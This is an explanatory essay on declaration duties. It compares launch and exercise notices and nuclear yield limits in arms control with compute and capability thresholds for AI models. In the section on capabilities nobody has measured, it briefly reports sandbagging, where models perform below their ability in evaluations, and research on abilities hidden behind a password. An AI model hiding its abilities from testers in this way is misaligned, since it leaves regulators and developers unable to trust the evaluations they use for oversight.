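# Activity-triggered and achievement-triggered declaration duties in arms control and AI

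## What a declaration duty is and what can trigger it

A declaration duty is an obligation to give another party specified information once, at regular intervals, or when a particular event occurs. States have taken on such duties for decades under arms control agreements, in which they agree to limit their weapons or tell one another about them. They report how many missiles they have, list their nuclear facilities, and give notice of military exercises and missile launches. More recently, legislators have placed comparable duties on companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI), and some companies have made similar commitments voluntarily.

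The drafters of a declaration duty have to choose its trigger, the fact that obliges a party to make a declaration. A state might owe notice because it is doing something, such as testing a missile, or because it has become able to do something, such as hit a target 5,500 kilometres away. The two often occur together, but a test can fail, and a state can gain an ability without any test.

### Declaration, notification and verification

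Treaties use the words "declaration" and "notification" inconsistently. *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR) and the London research centre VERTIC, says there are "no universally agreed definitions" and offers working ones. A declaration is a statement in which a treaty party sets out its current situation or shows that it is keeping its obligations. States often make one when a treaty enters into force, as a baseline for comparing later figures. A notification is the official notice a party must give when it is "about to or has just undertaken a treaty-related activity". The term "declaration duty" covers both, because both require a party to tell others something they may not know.

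Verification is finding out whether parties are keeping an agreement. Caughley, in *Nuclear Disarmament Verification*, divides it into three steps: monitoring what a party does, analysing any evidence of a breach, and determining whether a breach has occurred. UNIDIR and VERTIC count declarations as a passive verification technique, but it helps to separate the two, because a state can make a true and timely declaration that nobody can check, and states can verify without any declaration by using national technical means (their own satellites, seismometers, radars and other sensors). Verification means much the same in writing on AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses the word for processes or tools that give one party more confidence that another is following the rules, typically by detecting violations.

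The handbook's definition of a notification ties the notice to an activity, so it does not cover a state that has merely discovered that it can now do something new. UNIDIR and VERTIC list exercises, troop movements, redeployments and the introduction of new weapon systems among the typical subjects of notices. Introducing a weapon comes closest to reporting a new capability, but the state gives notice because it is bringing the weapon into service, perhaps long after its engineers knew that the weapon worked.

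### Four triggers and one missile

Suppose a state is building a new long-range missile. Other states could require it to announce the test flight, the range the missile has reached, a crash, or the number of missiles deployed. Each duty would have a different trigger.

The duty to announce the test flight has an activity trigger. It arises because the state plans, is carrying out or has completed an activity, regardless of the result, so a missile that blows up on the pad requires the same notice as one that reaches its target. The notice is due at a set time before the flight or soon after it. Launch notices come beforehand because their purpose, according to Pacific Forum's *Mitigating Miscalculation* (2026), is to signal that a launch is a test rather than an attack. The state can easily tell when the duty has arisen because it sets the launch date itself, and only marginal cases, such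 as firing an engine on a test stand, need a careful definition. Outsiders with radars and satellites can compare the launches they see with the notices they received. Other activities are much harder to see, such as designing a warhead on computers, which satellites cannot photograph.

The duty to announce the attained range has an achievement trigger. It arises because the state now has a capability, however it acquired it, so a missile bought abroad would count as much as one built at home. This is attractive because the capability is what worries the state's neighbours. But the duty has no obvious due date. The drafters could choose the moment when the missile is first able to fly 5,500 kilometres, or the later moment when the state knows that it can. They would also have to define "able" by specifying how heavy a warhead the missile must carry, and whether a calculation is enough or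 a certain number of successful flights is needed. The state holds the data and has to judge first whether the missile has reached the range, and it may have good reason to prefer one answer.

An outsider who tracks the flight learns how far the missile flew. That distance is only a lower bound on the missile's range, since a state can send it up on a steep path or shut the engine down early. Telemetry, the data a missile generates during a flight test, helps outsiders estimate the range more closely. Two START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the first between the United States and the Soviet Union and the second between the United States and Russia, had provisions for exchanging telemetry. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) compares those provisions. If the missile has never flown, outsiders can only estimate its range.

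Existing notices can come close to this kind of duty without being an example of it. Under New START, a party had to give notice when a prototype missile emerged. The US Department of Defense has published the form, which has fields for the missile's length, diameter, identifier and location, the date, and other technical data where applicable, but no field for range. The notice describes the missile itself, and the recipient has to work out what it can do.

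People sometimes confuse two other duties with these. The first is a duty with an incident trigger, which arises because something has gone wrong or caused harm, such as a crash. Like an achievement duty, it depends on an outcome, but the outcome reveals little about ability. A missile that has met every design goal can still crash on its tenth flight, and a missile can pass the agreed range without any mishap. The report is due after the event, often within days. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, companies that have signed must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to the law firm BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The operator makes the first judgement by comparing the event with a list of harms. Outsiders' ability to check depends on where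 the harm occurs. Neighbours can see wreckage that lands in their fields, but the state's own staff may be the only witnesses to a crash inside a closed test range.

A holdings declaration states the weapons, materials or facilities that a party has on a given date, such as the number of missiles it has deployed. The treaty sets the date, so nobody has to decide whether the duty has arisen, only what to count. Outsiders can also do the counting. START I, for example, obliged each side, on request, to take the covers off its missile silos for a time so that the other side's satellites could look in. Further notices keep the figures current between counts. START I's *Protocol on Notifications*, as reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, lists notices about data on treaty-limited items as its first category. Because the figures describe weapons that work, a holdings declaration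 can look like a statement of capability, but it can also conceal a capability. A state with a single successful prototype and no missiles in service would truthfully declare that it had deployed none.

### Two ways to get the trigger wrong

Any trigger can produce two errors. It may require a party to declare harmless things, or it may allow the party to leave dangerous ones undeclared.

A duty to announce every test flight can produce useless notices and also miss important developments. Neighbouring states learn almost nothing from the fortieth flight of an old missile, yet the state testing it must announce it, and officials abroad must read that notice alongside the few that matter. A state that buys a finished missile and never flies it owes no notice. Drafters can limit the duty to flights of new types, which reduces the number of useless notices, but a dangerous modification of an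 old type may then go unannounced.

An achievement trigger applies only to the dangerous fact itself, so in principle it avoids both missed and needless declarations. In practice, a state may still not declare because it has not tested, has tested badly, or disputes that the result meets the definition. Drafters who set the level low to be safe will also cause needless declarations. The choice between the two triggers therefore depends largely on whether someone can establish the achievement reliably and at about the time it happens. That is difficult for a missile's range and may be even harder for AI.

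### The same duties applied to AI

In AI, the test flight corresponds to the training run, the process in which a model learns from data. The crash corresponds to a serious incident, the deployed missiles to the computer chips or data centres that a developer owns, and the missiles' range to what the finished model can do.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build a general-purpose model in stages. In pre-training, the first stage, they use tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months to expose the model to enormous amounts of text, images or other data. Post-training then refines the model, for example by rewarding good answers. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in these stages, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. It is convenient for lawmakers because a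 developer can estimate it before the run begins. EU law presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 FLOP, according to European Commission guidelines quoted by PPC Land (2025).

The number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what matters, and both errors follow from that. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* points out that the Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy". In a statement on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, the chairs who drafted the safety chapter of the EU code wrote that they had assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would come under its duties. The legal definition of systemic risk concerns models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. A fixed threshold may have picked those out when only a handful of models exceeded it, but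 as training runs grow, it covers models that are no longer close to the most advanced.

A trigger based on training compute can also miss dangerous models, which is the less visible error. Bengio and colleagues found that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training, which takes only moderate computing power, and from letting models compute for longer when someone uses them, which is not part of training. They also describe distillation, in which a smaller model learns by imitating the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. This step would add very little to a count of the smaller model's training operations.

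The alternative is to look at what a model can do. An evaluation is a structured test of a model's abilities or of how it tends to behave. Its result depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the model's full ability. The AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced models, describes elicitation techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. They include better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, picking the best of many answers, and software that lets the model work through a task in steps. The institute estimates that elicitation could improve results as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. If that is right, a model trained with between 5 × 10^23 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the European threshold, could with good elicitation match an unaided model trained at the threshold. According to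 Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the EU code asks its signatories for state-of-the-art elicitation that also matches what likely misusers could manage.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a developer or regulator requires some action, such as stronger security. It is AI's closest equivalent to the 5,500-kilometre range in the missile example, but developers disagree on where to set it and what unit to use. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares their wording on cyberattacks. OpenAI's "High" level concerns what the model can do, such as automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, while Google DeepMind's level concerns how much additional harm to expect. A model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.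 Companies also often rely on private internal tests, so outsiders struggle to confirm that a model has crossed a threshold even when they know the wording.

Internal deployment is a developer's own use of a model it has not released. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have more capable systems in-house than those they offer the public. A declaration duty triggered only by release would miss these systems.

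Even the proposals closest to arms control have to weigh how much a declaration reveals. A missile count reveals little about how to build a missile. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws a similar contrast between declarations of compute ownership, which describe data centres, and declarations of compute use, which are far more sensitive because they would contain a company's model and algorithms. Declarations of ownership, like missile counts, are easier to make but reveal less about what anyone has achieved.

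### Abilities that nobody has measured yet

Engineers design a missile for a certain range, so before its first flight they have a fair idea of how far it will go. AI developers have no comparable design for a model's abilities. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model to improve its performance on a broad objective, such as predicting the next word, and specific abilities form in the process. Bengio and colleagues call some of these abilities emergent, meaning that they appear in training without anyone expecting them, and that even a developer who knows every detail of the set-up would struggle to forecast them. When training ends, the model may be able to do something that nobody intended or has tested.

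A failed test does not immediately settle whether a model has an ability, because the testers may not have found the way to elicit it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites a finding by the evaluation group METR that, on certain autonomous tasks, differences in elicitation changed results much more than differences between model versions did. METR (2024) had advised evaluators that it is hard to put an upper bound on what clever prompting and tools might achieve. *The Elicitation Game* says that some abilities have come to light long after a model's release. The paper describes training models to hide an ability behind a password and then trying to recover it by other means. In experiments, researchers have also observed sandbagging, in which models perform below their ability in evaluations.

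An AI capability can be dated from the day it is present in the model, the day someone first gets the model to show it, or the day the developer accepts that it meets the threshold. A duty with an achievement trigger has to specify which date counts. If notice is due as soon as the capability exists, a developer can be in breach without knowing it. Requiring notice only once an evaluation has shown the capability lets a developer put off the duty, perhaps indefinitely, by testing late or half-heartedly.

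Range raises a milder version of this problem. The typical declarations and notifications that UNIDIR and VERTIC list concern what a state holds or does, and none is triggered by the state attaining a capability. When negotiators wanted notice of an event, why did they require it for activities rather than achievements? And can notices of training runs and evaluations substitute for a notice that an AI model has crossed a capability threshold?

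## Advance notice of missile launches and military exercises

Launch and exercise notices are the most familiar arms control duties triggered by an activity. Both exist because a peaceful activity can look like the start of a war. Maitre (2023) notes in *The HCoC and Strategic Risk Reduction* that American and Russian sensors can detect a missile on its launch pad and follow it to impact, but the people watching may struggle to tell a test or a civilian rocket from an attack.

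### From 1971 to the 1988 agreement

The United States and the Soviet Union first required notice of the launches that looked most threatening. Under the Accident Measures Agreement of 1971, each had to announce any planned missile launch that would go beyond its own territory toward the other. Neither had to announce tests in which the missile would land within its own borders.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 covered missile tests over the high seas, but only through notices to airmen and mariners, which are routine safety warnings that temporarily close an area of sea or airspace. These notices need not identify the hazard, according to the official history in the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, so a notice for a missile test may look the same as one for gunnery practice. The SALT II treaty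 of 1979 would have added multiple launches of intercontinental missiles, but not single launches within national territory or any launches from submarines. The United States never ratified it.

In 1982 President Reagan proposed notice of every launch of an intercontinental or submarine-launched ballistic missile. Negotiators drafted the rule as part of the START talks, then took it out and signed it separately in Moscow on 31 May 1988. At least 24 hours before a launch, each side must send the other the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land. The message goes through the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange arms control notices. It stays valid for four days, so a short delay requires no second message. A cancellation doesn't require one either.

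The 1988 notice contains very little about the missile. The testing state does not have to name the type, say whether it is new, give its range, accuracy or payload, or report afterwards whether the test succeeded. A recipient can measure the distance between the launch and impact areas only roughly, because the testing state decides how large an impact area to declare and, for a submarine, may give the launch area as one quadrant of an ocean. Even an exact distance would be only a lower bound on the missile's range. START I later added the missile's type, according to Pacific Forum, and the radio frequencies on which it would broadcast its flight data. These additions made the flight easier to observe, but the testing state still did not have to declare what the missile could do.

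### The Norwegian rocket of 1995

On 25 January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the northern lights. Russian early-warning crews took it for a possible missile from an American submarine. Norway had launched 607 scientific rockets since 1962, according to the Nuclear Museum, but this one, a Black Brant XII, was much bigger than the earlier ones and about the size of an American Trident II missile.

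Norway had given notice five weeks earlier, on 21 December 1994, when its foreign ministry wrote to the embassies in Oslo. The ministry named the rocket, said it had four stages and listed the areas where each stage would fall, the last about 1,800 kilometres to the north. It was much less specific about timing, saying the launch could take place on any morning between 15 January and 10 February, depending on scientific conditions.

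Accounts differ on what went wrong in Moscow. The Nuclear Museum says a bureaucratic error most likely kept the letter from reaching Russian officials. Maitre writes that the Russian foreign ministry failed to pass it on to the relevant services. The letter may also have arrived without anyone noticing that this rocket would be unlike the hundreds before it. It contained clues to the rocket's size, but no statement that the rocket was larger than anything Norway had launched from the site. In that case, the notice failed because readers had to work out for themselves what was new about a familiar activity.

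The danger is also disputed. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn’t Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age. Nikolai Sokov, who had worked at the Soviet and Russian foreign ministries, wrote that the alert reached President Yeltsin's "nuclear briefcase" but that the system returned to normal within minutes, reportedly before the alert reached launch crews. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russia's nuclear forces, doubts that the alert reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He rated the incident 3 out of 10 for seriousness and added that Russian practice is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil before retaliating. Sokov and Podvig disagree about the briefcase, but both describe an alarm that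 ended well short of a decision to launch. Their accounts make Pry's hard to accept, though the original mistake still happened.

### The later agreements

Other states have since adopted their own launch notices. The table compares the four arrangements in use. It draws on the State Department's text, SIPRI's *The International Code of Conduct Against Ballistic Missile Proliferation* (2002), India's Ministry of External Affairs' *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, and Pacific Forum's summary of the Russia-China agreement.

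| Arrangement | Launches covered | When notice is due | What the notice contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States–Soviet Union, 1988 | All intercontinental and submarine-launched ballistic missiles | At least 24 hours before | Planned date, launch area, impact area |
| Hague Code of Conduct, 2002 | Ballistic missiles and space rockets | Before launch, with no minimum period | Generic class, launch window, launch area, planned direction |
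| India–Pakistan, 2005 | Test flights of surface-to-surface ballistic missiles | At least three days before a five-day window | First and last day of the window |
| Russia–China, 2009 | Ballistic missiles with a range over 2,000 km fired in specified directions, and space rockets | Between 30 days and 24 hours before | Category, launch area, date and time, plus impact area for missiles or direction for space rockets |

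India and Pakistan exchange the least detailed notices, which cover ballistic missile tests. The form has blanks for the two governments and the dates, followed by a fixed sentence confirming that the test will respect the agreement's minimum distances from the border, which are 40 kilometres for the launch site and 75 kilometres for the impact area. Pacific Forum points out that a state can carry out several launches within the notified dates.

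Russia and China exchange more detail, but after their agreement's first five years, either side could withhold notice of two missile launches a year. When the two governments signed it, Li Daguang of China's National Defense University called missile launches "core state secrets" that countries rarely disclose, Arms Control Today reported. The two sides have extended the agreement until December 2030. It limits notification by launch direction, which made sense when China fired its long-range tests north and north-east, towards Russia. Pacific Forum argues that these limits make less sense now that missiles fly further and China has tested a weapon that can reach Russia even when launched in the opposite direction.

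The Russia-China agreement uses range only to define which launches count, so a notice reveals that the missile belongs to a class that can fly more than 2,000 kilometres. The Hague Code's "generic class" also indicates range, because calling a missile intercontinental places it in a known band of ranges. Under all four arrangements, the duty is triggered by a launch, so none covers missiles that are never launched.

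The Hague Code is the only one of these arrangements open to all states, and it has the loosest terms. It is a political commitment rather than a treaty and does not define the missiles it covers. Maitre found that some subscribers ignore missiles with a range below 500 kilometres. Compliance has also been uneven. Russia started sending notices in 2004 and stopped in 2008, complaining among other things that the United States was sending none. The United States began sending them only in 2010.

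All four arrangements leave out cruise missiles, which fly under power and can manoeuvre throughout their flight. In South Asia this gap was clear from the start, because Pakistan had tested its first cruise missile less than two months before it signed the 2005 agreement. In March 2022 India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which crashed more than 100 kilometres inside Pakistan. Advance notice could not have helped, because the launch was unplanned. A duty to report the accident would have been more useful because, according to Pacific Forum, India did not use its hotlines to Pakistan and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later.

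In 2000 Washington and Moscow agreed to go much further by setting up a joint centre in Moscow where Russian and American officers would share early-warning data. A companion memorandum would have required notice before and after each launch of any missile that travelled and climbed more than 500 kilometres. Disputes over missile defence, funding and liability kept either plan from coming into operation. The more modest 1988 agreement has outlasted both. Russia says it went on sending notices after it stopped implementing New START in February 2023, and in 2024 it gave Washington notice before firing an Oreshnik missile at Ukraine. Pacific Forum infers that the exchange continued after New START expired in February 2026, chiefly from the fact that neither government has accused the other of stopping.

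### China's notices and the dispute of August 2026

The Hague Code has 145 subscribers, but China, North Korea, Pakistan, Iran and Israel are not among them. China also has no launch notice agreement with the United States. Pacific Forum suggests that Beijing may fear that giving notice would let American intelligence know when to watch.

China has nevertheless given notice of two recent tests over the Pacific. The earlier one, on 25 September 2024, was its first intercontinental missile test there since 1980. Beijing said it had informed "relevant countries", which press reports identified as the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand. Pacific Forum took the notice as a hopeful sign that China might accept a formal agreement.

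The second test, on 6 July 2026, caused more friction. A Chinese submarine fired a missile with a dummy warhead into the Pacific at 12:01 p.m. Beijing time, and Xinhua's *Chinese navy conducts test launch of strategic missile by submarine* (2026) again reported that China had notified relevant countries in advance. The US State Department complained that the notice came only hours before the launch and lacked key details (Frontado, *US says China gave only hours’ warning before Pacific submarine missile launch*, 2026). Nonproliferation.eu's *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026) records that Australia, Japan and New Zealand confirmed China had told them beforehand, but they too expressed concern about the test.

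On 11 August 2026, the United States and 40 other governments called on every state that launches long-range missiles or space rockets to give at least 24 hours' notice. The *Joint Statement on Notifications of Ballistic Missile Launches* (2026), published by Finland's Ministry for Foreign Affairs, was delivered to the Conference on Disarmament, the negotiating body in Geneva. The governments took the notice period from practice under the 1988 agreement, and the suggested contents of the notices almost word for word from the Hague Code. They asked for no performance data and assured reluctant states that such arrangements "do not constrain any nation's military development or operational needs".

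China's ambassador, Li Chijiang, rejected the criticism at the same meeting. CGTN's *China rejects US 'political manipulation' over missile test notification* (2026) reports the American charge that China gave at most two hours' notice, and gave some of the countries concerned none. Li answered that China is not bound by the Code because it does not subscribe to it, and that its notice was a gesture of goodwill. He added that China had carried out only three intercontinental missile tests, while the United States had carried out more than any other country. Li is right that the Code does not bind China, but even if it did, it would not have settled the argument over timing, because it sets no minimum notice period.

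### Thresholds for military exercises

A military exercise raises the same worry as a missile test, but over weeks instead of minutes. Troops who have left barracks with fuel and ammunition are partly ready for war, whatever their government says they are doing. In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, European and North American states agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres involving more than 25,000 troops. The Vienna Document, adopted in 1990 and last revised in 2011, replaced that rule with stricter ones. It is a political commitment among members of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE).

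A state must now give notice at least 42 days before an exercise that involves at least 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 heavy artillery pieces. For amphibious landings and parachute assaults, the threshold is 3,000 troops. The notice covers the exercise's purpose, dates, area, level of command and forces. States do not have to show what new capabilities their forces have gained, except under a separate provision on demonstrating new types of major weapon.

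The duty to invite foreign observers starts at a higher threshold of 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, though the thresholds for armoured vehicles and artillery are the same as for notification. Observers learn much more than a notice contains. War on the Rocks lists briefings on the scenario, conversations with individual soldiers and flights over the exercise area.

Unannounced alerts are exempt from the 42-day notice requirement. If the troops themselves had no warning, the state need only notify others when the activity begins, and it need not admit observers unless the activity lasts longer than 72 hours. The exemption has a legitimate purpose, because an alert known six weeks ahead cannot test how troops respond without warning, but it also allows very large forces to move without advance notice to other states. On 26 February 2014, President Putin ordered a snap exercise of about 150,000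 troops as Russian forces were taking control of Crimea.

### How one exercise becomes several

The thresholds apply to land forces that take part in the same exercise under a single operational command. A state can therefore avoid them by dividing an exercise among separate commands, without reducing the number of troops. If a state declares one exercise with 36,000 troops, it must give notice and invite observers. If it declares three exercises of 12,000 under separate commands, it must give notice of each but need not invite observers. With five exercises of 7,200, it need not do either, provided that the tanks and guns also stay below the limits. Satellite photographs of the camps would not show whether the five headquarters are following one plan.

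NATO governments accused Russia of doing this in Zapad 2017, a joint exercise with Belarus that September. The two countries announced 12,700 troops, 300 below the level for observers, and about 250 tanks, also below the observer level. Oxford Analytica's *Russian war games may alarm but have limited scope* breaks the troop total down into 7,200 Belarusians, 3,000 Russians in Belarus and 2,500 troops in Russia. Belarus had 10,200 troops on its soil, over the 9,000 threshold for formal notice, and gave notice. Russia gave none, according to NATO (2017), and the 2,500 troops it declared at home would not have required it.

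Outside estimates were several times higher, although they also differed widely from one another:

- General Ben Hodges, who commanded US ground forces in Europe, put the number at over 40,000. In AFP's *More than 40,000 troops in Russian war games, US general says* (2017), Hodges said that Russia had split the drills into smaller events to get round the reporting rules.
- Independent estimates were around 70,000, as Newsweek's *Russia's Zapad 17 War Game* (2017) reported.
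- NATO counted nearly 100,000 troops between the Arctic and eastern Ukraine, according to Nordwall (2017), in *NATO Challenges Russia on Scope of War Games*.

Russia called the exercise strictly defensive and stood by its figure. Alexander Grushko, its ambassador to NATO, objected to what the allies were counting. The dispute was more about which of that month's drills belonged to Zapad than about the number of soldiers. Russian commentators also accused the West of habitually inflating the numbers. Jamestown Foundation's *Zapad 2017* partly agrees, describing the forecast of 100,000 as massively exaggerated, but it calls Russia's claim to have stayed below 13,000 certainly false. Even Hodges's figure, the lowest of the three, is about three times the official one.

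Russia's record also suggests that it understates the size of its exercises. NATO officials told DW that Russia had declared fewer than 13,000 troops for every exercise since 1991. It announced 12,000 or 12,500 for Zapad 2013, but later reports estimated at least 75,000.

The next serious test came in early 2022, when Russia had massed more than 100,000 troops near Ukraine and sent some of them to Belarus for an exercise called Allied Resolve. Russia's deputy defence minister, Alexander Fomin, said the exercise would stay below the Vienna Document's thresholds, but NATO expected about 30,000 Russian combat troops in Belarus alone. Russia also said that it could move forces as it liked on its own territory, that they threatened nobody and that it had no plan to invade.

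Ukraine then invoked another Vienna Document provision, which lets a state request an explanation of unusual military activity and expect a reply within 48 hours. Ukraine said it received no reply, and Russia stayed away from the OSCE meeting that Ukraine then requested. Allied Resolve was due to end on 20 February. That day the Belarusian defence minister announced that the troops would stay, citing tension in eastern Ukraine, and four days later Russian forces crossed from Belarus and advanced on Kyiv. Other governments had watched the build-up on satellite images for months, so a truthful notice would have added little to what they knew about troop numbers, and it could not have resolved their main question of whether Russia would attack.

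## The limit on nuclear test yields

A state must give notice of a launch however the flight turns out, but it breaks a limit on the size of nuclear explosions only if an explosion proves too large. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted such a limit in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which President Nixon and General Secretary Brezhnev signed on 3 July 1974. It bans underground nuclear weapon tests with a yield above 150 kilotons, equivalent to 150,000 tons of TNT and about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. A 1963 treaty had already banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

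The 150-kiloton limit was a compromise. According to Ifft's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, which gives the view of the American delegation's deputy head, the Americans expected to settle between 100 and 200 kilotons. The State Department wanted a lower number and the Defense Department a higher one. Large tests in Nevada were also shaking buildings in Las Vegas. On the Soviet side, Timerbaev (2007) recalls in *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that he expected 100, 200 or 300 kilotons. Both delegations left the choice to their leaders. Neither account ties 150 kilotons to a point at which weapons become more dangerous, but the limit constrained both sides. Between 1972 and 1976, the Soviet Union reportedly carried out at least 24 tests above 150 kilotons and the United States at least 13.

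The negotiators also had to decide what counted as a weapon test, since the Soviet Union used nuclear explosives to dig and to put out oil-well fires. They chose to define tests by location instead of intent, so each side declared its weapon test sites, and any nuclear explosion inside them counts as a weapon test. A companion treaty of 1976 covers explosions elsewhere and applies the same 150-kiloton limit to individual explosions.

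### Slight, unintended breaches

Weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly. In 1954 the American test Bravo produced 15 megatons, more than twice what its designers expected, according to *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), a study by the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress. The negotiators therefore agreed that "one or two slight, unintended breaches per year" would not count as violations. Such a breach would still be a cause for concern and a subject for consultations, but the understanding did not oblige the state to announce it.

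The wording gives no numerical limit for "slight". It also depends on what the testing state had planned, which other states could not see. They had only the seismic signal, which would be the same whether a 170-kiloton yield was accidental or deliberate.

The limit took effect on 31 March 1976. Neither country had ratified the treaty, but each said it would observe the limit. The US Senate held back partly because it doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. The original protocol provided for an exchange of geological data and the yields of two calibration explosions from each distinct testing area. This data might have improved the measurements, but the exchange would happen only after ratification. Even then, the data might not have resolved much of the doubt, because the protocol gave neither side a way to check the yields it received.

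### Estimating a yield from a distance

Outsiders estimate the yield of an underground test from the waves it sends through the Earth. They measure the size of a particular wave, correct for distance and express the result as a magnitude on a logarithmic scale. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the general relationship between magnitude and yield:

M = A + B log Y + bias correction

Here M is the magnitude and Y the yield in kilotons. Seismologists work out the constants A and B from explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences between test sites. The US government kept its own constants secret. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests*, published a version for large explosions in Nevada, based on yields that the government had declassified:

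log10 Y = 1.25 mb − 4.95

mb is the magnitude of the P waves, compression waves that travel through the Earth's interior. These figures give A = 3.96 and B = 0.8 in the general form.

The Nevada formula overestimates the yields of tests at the main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The rock deep beneath the Nevada site is unusually hot and absorbs much of the P waves' energy. The Soviet site sits on old, cold rock that transmits the waves much better, so the same bomb produces a higher magnitude there. Large Soviet tests after 1976 reached a magnitude of about 6.2, for which the formula gives log10 Y = 1.25 × 6.2 − 4.95 = 2.80, or about 630 kilotons, more than four times the limit.

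To correct for this, a seismologist subtracts the offset between the sites, b, from the Soviet magnitude before using the formula:

log10 Y = 1.25 (mb − b) − 4.95

Omitting the offset multiplies the estimated yield by 10^(1.25b). The table shows the effect of the correction. Its last column assumes a true offset of 0.45, the value Evernden and Marsh favoured for Semipalatinsk.

| Correction (magnitude units) | Estimated yield of a Soviet test of magnitude 6.2 | Estimated yield of a Soviet test that was really 150 kilotons |
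|---|---|---|
| None | 631 kilotons | 548 kilotons |
| 0.20 | 355 kilotons | 308 kilotons |
| 0.35 | 230 kilotons | 200 kilotons |
| 0.45 | 173 kilotons | 150 kilotons |

The US government adopted a correction of 0.2 in 1977. If Evernden and Marsh were right about the offset, that correction made a test at the limit look twice as large as it was. Officials later raised the correction several times.

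The best evidence for a large offset came from surface waves, which largely bypass the hot rock under Nevada. For 33 Soviet tests, the uncorrected P-wave formula gave yields three to four times higher than surface waves did. A correction of 0.45 made the two estimates agree at Semipalatinsk, and P-wave travel times independently supported the same figure. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated the offset at 0.3 to 0.4.

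The offset probably varied from place to place. Ringdal (1989) compared magnitudes with yields that Soviet authorities had since published. Two explosions in different parts of the Shagan River testing area, within the Semipalatinsk site, differed in offset by 0.13 units. In Evernden and Marsh's formula, that difference changes the estimated yield by about 45%.

### The charge of cheating

On 23 January 1984 President Reagan told Congress that a number of Soviet tests were a "likely violation" of the treaty, but he called the evidence "ambiguous" and said that officials had been "unable to reach a definitive conclusion" (Reagan Library, 1984). A later U.S. directive, *NSDD 161*, used evidence from 1984 to confirm the finding, and Reagan's report of March 1987 repeated the charge (Reagan Library, 1987).

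The case rested on two observations. Several Soviet tests had higher magnitudes than American tests of 150 kilotons, and the largest explosions in Kazakhstan grew markedly about two years after the treaty was signed. If the Soviet Union had at first tested up to the limit, its later tests must have exceeded it.

The difference in geology could explain the higher magnitudes. As for the growth, nobody had shown that the early tests were at the limit. Similar growth had occurred in the two years before the treaty, and Soviet planners might have moved their larger tests from Novaya Zemlya, their Arctic site, to Kazakhstan. These replies greatly weakened the charge but could not prove that every test had complied.

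Seismologists who rejected the charge also disagreed about the yields. Lynn Sykes and colleagues calculated yields of 140 to 176 kilotons, with a mean of about 153, for the six largest tests in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. They used P waves and a correction of 0.35, and the Office of Technology Assessment published their results. Evernden and Marsh used a larger correction, which should have produced lower yields, yet their mean for five large tests was about 175 kilotons. The two calculations must have differed in their formulas, magnitudes or choice of tests. Evernden and Marsh argued that a small error could account for the apparent excess. Raising their correction from 0.45 to 0.50 would have reduced 175 kilotons to about 152.

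The whole series of tests was more informative than any single test. About 10 of more than 200 Soviet tests had best estimates above 150 kilotons, and the same method put roughly as many American tests over the limit. Some estimates above the limit are inevitable, because if a state carries out many tests at exactly 150 kilotons and the errors are random, about half will appear to exceed it.

In early 1987, Pentagon official Robert Barker told senators that a Soviet test estimated at 150 kilotons could have been as large as 300. He was applying an uncertainty factor of two, meaning that the true yield should lie between half and twice the estimate 95% of the time. The Office of Technology Assessment replied that a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of being estimated at 150 or below. The chance of three such tests in a row being estimated that low was about 1 in 64,000.

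That last figure is too reassuring because it assumes that the errors vary independently from test to test. The same study attributed most of the uncertainty near 150 kilotons to the unknown offset, which would skew the yield estimates for a series of tests in the same direction. A more convincing reply was that Soviet planners could exploit this error only if the Americans were underestimating Soviet yields and the planners knew it, whereas the surface waves suggested that the Americans were overestimating them.

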